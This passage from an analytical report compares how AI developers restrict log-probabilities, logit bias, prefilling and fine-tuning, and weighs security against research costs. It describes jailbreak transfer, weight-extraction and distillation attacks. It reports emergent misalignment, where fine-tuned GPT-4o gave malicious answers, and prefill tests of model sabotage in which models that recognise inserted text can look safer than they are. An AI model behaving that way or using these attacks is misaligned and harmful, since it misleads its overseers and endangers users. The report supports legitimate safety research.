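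xAI went the other way and gives no reason. It marks several settings, such as stop sequences, as unavailable on reasoning models, but it ties the end of log-probabilities to a version number, Grok 4.20. Earlier models could return up to eight alternatives per token. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* already lists Grok 4.7, so the exclusion covers several releases. If a customer's program asks a newer Grok model for log-probabilities, the API ignores the setting without an error. Mistral stopped handling unsupported settings that way in January 2024 and now rejects the request, which at least tells the customer what went wrong.

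OpenAI and xAI may have had security in mind. Log-probabilities help attackers search for jailbreaks, and they would also help with distillation, because a student model learns more from 20 weighted alternatives than from one chosen word. OpenAI's rule protects its strongest model, Astra, from both. But it leaves log-probabilities available on GPT-6 Luna, so an attacker could develop a jailbreak there and then try it on Astra, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did when they took a suffix from GPT-4 to Claude. OpenAI also tells customers to remove temperature under the same rule, which suggests a general policy on settings for reasoning models. I think that policy explains the change better than any single attack.

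### Logit bias

OpenAI updated its help article on logit bias in early December and still explains how to encourage or discourage a word. OpenAI limits the feature to "supported" models but doesn't name them there. In August 2025, Microsoft listed logit bias among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models on Azure didn't accept, along with log-probabilities and temperature. The GPT-6 guide doesn't list logit bias among the settings to remove, so it's unclear whether those models accept it.

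xAI's reference describes logit bias in full and then marks it "Unsupported", presumably because xAI copied the format of OpenAI's API so that customers could switch easily. DeepSeek's reference omits it. That leaves OpenAI as the only one of the six that clearly documents both features needed for the 2024 attack on model weights, and OpenAI has calculated log-probabilities before applying the bias since March of that year.

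DeepSeek uses the same placeholder as OpenAI, −9999.0, for the log-probability of a token outside the top 20. At OpenAI, the placeholder was part of a defence against attacks that extract a model's weights. DeepSeek has less need for that defence, since anyone can download the weights of at least some of its models.

OpenAI offers a stronger option for customers who used logit bias to keep answers within fixed limits. They can define a grammar, a set of rules for which sequences of characters are allowed, for the text that a model sends to a tool. For example, a grammar can restrict a whole product code to two letters and four digits, which is awkward to do by changing the scores of individual tokens.

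### Prefilling outside Anthropic

DeepSeek lets customers write the beginning of the answer and, when the model reasons first, the beginning of the reasoning. Peng and colleagues' tests showed that prefilled reasoning carries a separate risk, but DeepSeek's reference includes no results for its own models.

DeepSeek offers a feature called basic risk control, which checks the customer's input and the model's output, but the customer has to turn it on. The tokens it uses count towards the length of the answer, so the customer presumably pays for them. A company running a public chatbot may find this worthwhile, but an attacker would leave it off and face only DeepSeek's default checks, which the reference doesn't describe.

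Mistral AI and DeepSeek still allow prefilling, both through a `prefix` field in the model's messages. Neither company explains why it has kept the feature.

OpenAI's predicted outputs setting resembles prefilling. A customer supplies text that the answer will probably contain, such as a file in which only a few lines need to change. If the model's own tokens match the prediction, the API returns them faster. The prediction doesn't force the model to write anything, so it can't replace a refusal with an agreement.

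Anthropic's reason for ending forced tool use isn't known. According to DeepSeek's reference, DeepSeek rejects forced tool calls while a model is thinking but accepts them once the customer turns thinking off. This supports the idea that forced calls and thinking conflict technically, but it doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects forced calls even with thinking off.

### Fine-tuning outside OpenAI

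Among developers with closed models, Google is the clearest alternative to OpenAI, which is winding down its fine-tuning service while Google has extended its own to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Microsoft still offers fine-tuning of GPT-4o to existing customers and of GPT-5 to approved ones. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 in its own API on 11 December. After that, customers could use a fine-tuned GPT-5 only through Microsoft, if Microsoft keeps the model running.

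Mistral opened its fine-tuning API in June 2024. In July it released Mistral Large 2, its best model at the time, and let customers fine-tune it the same day, which OpenAI has never done with a new flagship. Mistral's changelog lists no new models for fine-tuning since then, but it doesn't announce a closure either. Mistral's API reference still includes the functions for managing training jobs, and its API definition has a flag for whether each model can be fine-tuned. A customer would have to check that flag to find out whether Mistral Large 4 can be fine-tuned.

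The changelog also does not mention any screening of training data. Mistral may still screen it, since a changelog might not record a check that existed from the start.

### The same model from different sellers

A model's API features can depend on who sells it. xAI's own API returns Grok's reasoning as text and lets customers adjust how much the model reasons. According to Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models*, Google's version has no separate field for the reasoning, only a count of reasoning tokens, and customers can't adjust the effort. Google's example uses Grok 4.1, so newer versions may differ. A customer who wants to check or copy the model's reasoning would do better to buy directly from xAI.

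A company can offer the same model through two interfaces with different features. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that Google built for programs written for OpenAI's API. A reply confirmed that this interface didn't support them yet. But Zhang and colleagues obtained log-probabilities from two Gemini 2.0 models for their study of number formats. An error message may reflect unfinished software, so it's poor evidence that a company has withdrawn a feature for safety.

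Anthropic's rules vary less between sellers. It sells Fable 5.1 directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its check on edited conversations started on the same dates everywhere. It also requires 30 days of data retention for the model, and Amazon keeps the traffic for the same period, so a distiller would gain little by switching to another seller.

AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* shows customers how to reach Astra through Amazon with OpenAI's own software library. When OpenAI sells Astra directly, its systems monitor the model's behaviour for misalignment and raise alerts. It's unconfirmed whether this monitoring extends to requests that arrive through Amazon, which keeps only flagged traffic for most OpenAI models.

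### Open-weight models

A customer who needs all four features can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, and run it on their own computers. They can then read and change any logit, write any part of the answer and train the model further. Examples include Mistral Medium 3.5, whose weights Mistral AI released in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

Running a model takes much less hardware than training it. GPT-OSS-120B has roughly 120 billion weights, which at four bits each take up about 60 GB and fit on one data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. Fine-tuning every weight ordinarily takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the training software also stores a correction and running averages for each one. That comes to 1,920 GB, or 24 such GPUs. LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights, needs far less, but many customers would still prefer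 to rent a fine-tuning service.

Large companies host other developers' open-weight models. Mistral AI sells access to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and to GLM 5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and Google Cloud offers GLM 5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. But each host decides which settings its API accepts, so customers may not get everything the weights allow. In the 2025 test of OpenRouter, fewer than a quarter of the endpoints returned log-probabilities.

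A host that fine-tunes open-weight models could screen uploads and verify customers as OpenAI did. The number of independent hosts that do so is unconfirmed. They have less reason to, because a customer they turn away can download the same weights and train them elsewhere. Checks would still stop people who lack the hardware or skill to do that, and would protect honest customers whose harmless data weakens a model's refusals.

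Mistral offers safeguards for deployed models, including moderation models and, since March 2026, custom guardrails that customers can attach to individual requests. Like DeepSeek's risk control, these help a business police its own users but don't prevent misuse by the business itself.

### Different choices after the same findings

All six developers could read about the published attacks, but they made different choices. Murphy and colleagues' attacks worked on fine-tunable models from both OpenAI and Google, but only OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, and it gives newer models and better prompting as the reason. The attacks therefore can't have made closure unavoidable. Anthropic described prefilling as an avenue for misuse when it removed the feature, but DeepSeek lets users prefill both answers and reasoning.

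Open weights explain part of the difference between developers. When Anthropic blocks prefilling, nobody outside the company can prefill its newest models. DeepSeek and Mistral would gain much less from blocking it on models that people can download, and they would inconvenience honest customers. OpenAI's choices fit this explanation, since it withholds prefilling from its API but published GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can prefill. Open weights don't explain why OpenAI and Google differ on fine-tuning, because both keep their main models closed. Commercial plans probably matter more there.

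Developers sometimes name outside research as the reason for a change. In August 2025, Mistral began adding an extra field to the pieces of text it streams to customers, because an eavesdropper could otherwise guess at an encrypted answer from the lengths of its tokens. It credited Microsoft researchers with reporting the problem and warned that the change might break some programs. OpenAI pads its streamed answers with random characters and gives the same kind of attack as the reason. xAI's silence about log-probabilities is only weak evidence that no attack was involved, because OpenAI also made no general announcement when it changed its API in response to an attack in March 2024.

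## What the restrictions cost developers and researchers

When Anthropic stopped accepting prefills on new models in February 2026, it also broke programs that had been using the feature by accident. The API for the newer Claude models rejects any request that ends with a message from the model, because it treats that message as the start of an answer to continue. Some programs regularly ended their requests this way, often after a tool had run, and older Claude models had answered them.

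### Programs that broke when prefilling ended

Pipecat, an open-source toolkit for voice assistants, was one of the programs affected. It crashed when Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a tool, as jcbjoe reported in *Tool calls fail on Claude 4.6 models*. The suggested fix was to end each request with a blank user message, which LiveKit, a similar toolkit, had already done.

Agno, a toolkit for AI agents, released the same kind of fix on 2 April, eight weeks after Opus 4.6 came out. It now checks whether a Claude model accepts prefills and adds a final user message if it doesn't. Agno wrote in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that the old behaviour had caused "silent failures", so some customers may not have known what was wrong.

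These errors affected the software's users as well as its developers. In the Google forum thread *Bug*, a subscriber complained that Antigravity, Google's coding tool, had used up paid credits on a task and then crashed with the prefill error. Another user got around the problem by sending a short message such as "continue" after each long answer.

A blank message doesn't help customers who used prefilling on purpose. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax described extracting names from text by starting Claude's answer with the opening of a JSON object. ProAndMax wrote a small library that intercepts such a request and replaces the prefill with an instruction to begin with exactly that text. Customers can use it by changing one line of code, but an instruction is less reliable than a prefill.

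ProAndMax also complained that Anthropic had removed prefilling without a deprecation period. That was true of the new models, though older ones still accepted prefills.

Most of these repairs were small once the cause was known. Willison (2026) announced an updated command-line tool in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* on the day that model came out, and wrote that Anthropic's coding agent had done most of the work. The end of fine-tuning at OpenAI is harder on customers, because no change to their code will let them train a newer model there.

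### What researchers found by fine-tuning GPT-4o

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI reported that training models such as GPT-4o to write insecure code could make them behave maliciously outside coding too, which they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI keeps GPT-4o's weights secret, so an outside team could train it only through a fine-tuning API.

Quanta Magazine reported in *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) that researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security weakness. The data didn't label the code as insecure. After training, the model praised Nazis and said that AI should enslave humans. It gave malicious answers to a selected set of questions 20% of the time and to a larger set 5.9% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

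*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment that used the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment then largely disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the effect. It seems to matter that the model gave bad code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

This problem differs from the loss of refusals that researchers demonstrated in 2023. The model trained on insecure code still refused to give a recipe for napalm. Models the team trained to comply with harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than it did.

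Betley called it a "totally accidental finding". The team was studying whether models can describe their own behaviour and asked the model to rate its alignment with human values. The answer was 40 out of 100, so they investigated further.

OpenAI benefited from the discovery because it revealed a risk in a service the company was selling. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They could also examine GPT-4o's internal state, where they found a pattern associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Further training on 200 harmless examples fully reversed the effect of the insecure code,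 which suggests that a company running a fine-tuning service could fix the problem with little extra training.

Researchers outside OpenAI can do similar work on open-weight models. According to Fortune (2025), the original emergent misalignment effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Open-weight models also allow two kinds of experiment that a fine-tuning API doesn't. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used four open-weight models to trace internal patterns linked to misalignment back to stories about villains and domination in the initial training text. Training on those stories didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs made from the same material did. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking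 one set of internal patterns during training cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero.

Outsiders lose the chance to check whether the strongest closed models behave the same way, which matters because the effect varies so much between models. GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code, and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed less than GPT-4o. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1 and about 20% for GPT-4o. Larger or newer models may therefore be more vulnerable, though the training data also matters, and a few OpenAI models are weak evidence for a trend.

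Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on GPT-5 or later models through OpenAI's own service, but they could try it on Gemini 3.5 Flash through Google's.

### Measuring preferences and confidence

Log-probabilities make it much cheaper to measure what a model prefers or how sure it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that a researcher asks a model to choose between tea and coffee, and it gives "tea" 80% and "coffee" 20%. With log-probabilities, one request reveals both figures. Without them, the researcher has to ask repeatedly and count the answers. After n answers, the standard error of the estimate is

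`√(0.8 × 0.2 / n)`

so it takes 400 answers to bring the error down to two percentage points. A study with 1,000 such questions would need 400,000 answers instead of 1,000. For rare answers the difference is greater still, since a model that gives an answer 0.01% of the time will produce it only about once in 10,000 attempts.

In March 2024, OpenAI stopped customers from using logit bias to uncover hidden log-probabilities, which interrupted at least one study. A researcher was measuring how well GPT models could guess facts about an essay's author, such as sex and sexual orientation. The code used logit bias to get a log-probability for every possible label, and it suddenly stopped working. The study could continue because the labels were nearly always among the most likely tokens.

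The researcher objected that the change had made some research much harder and said they had heard of no real attempt to steal weights this way. On reflection, they somewhat supported disclosing the weakness and mainly blamed OpenAI for not announcing the change publicly. The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that the change was unnecessary, because a company that copied part of a rival's model would be unlikely to admit it.

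The later restrictions on reasoning models hinder this research more. Twenty log-probabilities are enough for most questions with a short list of answers, but researchers who study GPT-6 Astra get none and have to pay for repeated answers instead.

### Tests that put words in a model's mouth

Some safety tests examine situations that a model would rarely reach on its own. If a model began to sabotage its work once in 100,000 tasks, a tester would need about 100,000 tasks to see one case. The tester can instead write the first steps of the sabotage into the model's earlier turns and see whether it continues, as in the sabotage test of Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers also rely on prefilling in AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it can't be trusted, for example by replacing its suspicious outputs.

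Anthropic kept partial-turn prefill for its own automated audit of Opus 4.6. It has also published a modified version of the audit software, called Petri, but an outsider who runs Petri on Opus 4.6 through the public API can't use partial-turn prefill and so can't fully repeat Anthropic's audit. This probably makes little difference to the audit, because Anthropic expected only "modest additional value" from partial prefills. It matters more to a researcher who wants to check Anthropic's statement that full-turn prefill is less powerful than partial-turn prefill, because that requires trying both on the same model.

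### Models that recognise inserted text

Tests based on prefilling have a second problem, which would remain even if Anthropic restored the feature. A model may notice that it didn't write the inserted words and behave differently as a result. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), written largely at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how often this happens.

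The researchers started with 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only the questions a model always answered the same way. They then inserted text arguing for one side, as the model's reasoning, as the first 25 or so words of its answer, or as a complete earlier answer. Finally, they asked the model whether it had written everything attributed to it.

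When the text argued against its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised it as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the type of insertion. It never made the opposite mistake of disowning text that it had written. The paper also expresses this result as a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68%. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: how often the model recognises foreign text and how often it recognises its own. For the best case,

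`(35% + 100%) / 2 = 67.5%`

and for the worst it is 54.5%. Guessing would score 50%, so the higher-sounding figures describe the same modest ability.

Recognising the text and rejecting it were largely separate. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

| Inserted text | Recognised it but went along with it | Didn't recognise it but rejected it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
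| Beginning of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier answer | 4% | 28% |

A model's claim that it wrote the text therefore doesn't let a tester rule out a distorted result. In the second column, though, the model may have returned to its usual preference without suspecting anything.

In safety tests where the inserted turns described serious misbehaviour, Opus 4.5 disowned them 88% of the time. The researchers had no real examples of such misbehaviour by the model for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether it recognised foreign text or just disowned anything bad. A high rate alone doesn't show recognition, since on programming tasks Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work.

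The testing software also introduced some of the clues by accident. One program had left hidden tags in messages from GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a reason for its judgement. When the researchers merely asked models to continue an altered conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 mentioned the change, and they did so rarely.

Prefill tests can make a model look safer than it is if the model recognises inserted sabotage and refuses to continue it, because the tester may wrongly conclude that it would also stop sabotage it had started itself. The evidence supports treating the results with more caution, but not abandoning the tests, since Opus 4.5 missed most of the insertions in the controlled test. Testers can also improve the insertions by imitating the model's own style, which reduced the number that Opus 4.5 recognised.

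The researchers acknowledge that the study's need for prefilling limited their choice of models. They found 22 models on OpenRouter that accepted the insertions, and eight of these had enough stable preferences to test. The detailed results above concern Opus 4.5, the last Opus model that accepts partial prefills.

### Log-probabilities as a check on the company

Customers can also use log-probabilities to check whether a company has changed a model without telling them. For example, a hospital that tested a model in January would want to know if the company replaced it in March under the same name. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that this was a reason to keep log-probabilities available, even though they had just used log-probabilities to estimate the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

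A model's outputs lie in a small space that differs from model to model, so the space works as a signature. A customer who measured both this signature and the log-probabilities for fixed prompts could distinguish several kinds of change.

| Log-probabilities | Signature | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same | Same | No change |
| Different | Same | New hidden instructions, or retraining of only part of the model |
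| Different | Slightly different | A small LoRA addition to the weights |
| Different | Different | Full retraining |

Finlayson and colleagues tested the signature on snapshots of a small open model, Pythia-70M, taken at different points in its training. An output from one snapshot didn't fit the signatures of the snapshots before and after it. They left detecting LoRA additions to later work. They estimated that obtaining the signature of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo from an API that gives inconsistent answers would cost about $2,700. The same method could expose a company that secretly sells someone else's open-weight model.

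Without log-probabilities, a customer can still check a model for changes by rerunning a set of test questions, but small changes are hard to detect. The customer would need about 6,500 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 78% at the usual 5% significance level.

The security argument for the restrictions is that competitors and attackers can also use complete sets of probabilities to distill a model, reconstruct hidden prompts or extract the model's last layer. Finlayson and colleagues replied that distillation and prompt reconstruction were already known threats, that their method only made these attacks more efficient, and that a competitor can't copy a model just by knowing its width.

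That reply is weaker than it sounds, because a threat that becomes much cheaper to carry out also becomes more likely. But the conflict is mostly about complete sets of probabilities. The 20 log-probabilities that OpenAI kept in March 2024 are too few to reveal a signature, but a customer who regularly sends the same prompts can still use them to see that something has changed. Because OpenAI's answers vary randomly, the customer has to send each prompt several times. Customers would learn less about the kind of change, but they would get most of the practical benefit, and the model's last layer would stay hidden. This compromise isn't possible when a company returns no log-probabilities.

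### Access for outside researchers

AI developers could limit these problems by giving researchers features that they withhold from the public. OpenAI gave Qi and colleagues credits, and Anthropic gave Andriushchenko and colleagues free access. Such support makes the public API cheaper to use, but it doesn't restore features the developer has removed.

The 2023 attack on GPT-4 is a better precedent, because Zhan and colleagues could fine-tune the model when most customers could not. A developer could similarly give researchers access to prefilling. Anthropic would have little to build, since its own auditor already prefills Opus 4.6. It is unconfirmed whether academic researchers can qualify for Microsoft's restricted fine-tuning of GPT-5.

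Anthropic also had the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs test Opus 4.6. Whether any of them could use partial-turn prefill is unconfirmed. The institute's researchers chose the models for their main prefill experiment from those available on OpenRouter, so being official testers doesn't seem to have given them special access for it.

Even a generous programme would suit planned research better than unexpected discoveries. A team that wants to repeat a known attack can describe in advance what it needs and why. Betley's team, however, found emergent misalignment while studying something else, and could follow up the odd result without asking OpenAI to approve a new project. Researchers who depend on a developer's permission may also hesitate to publish results that embarrass the developer, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported some of the teams that attacked their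 models.
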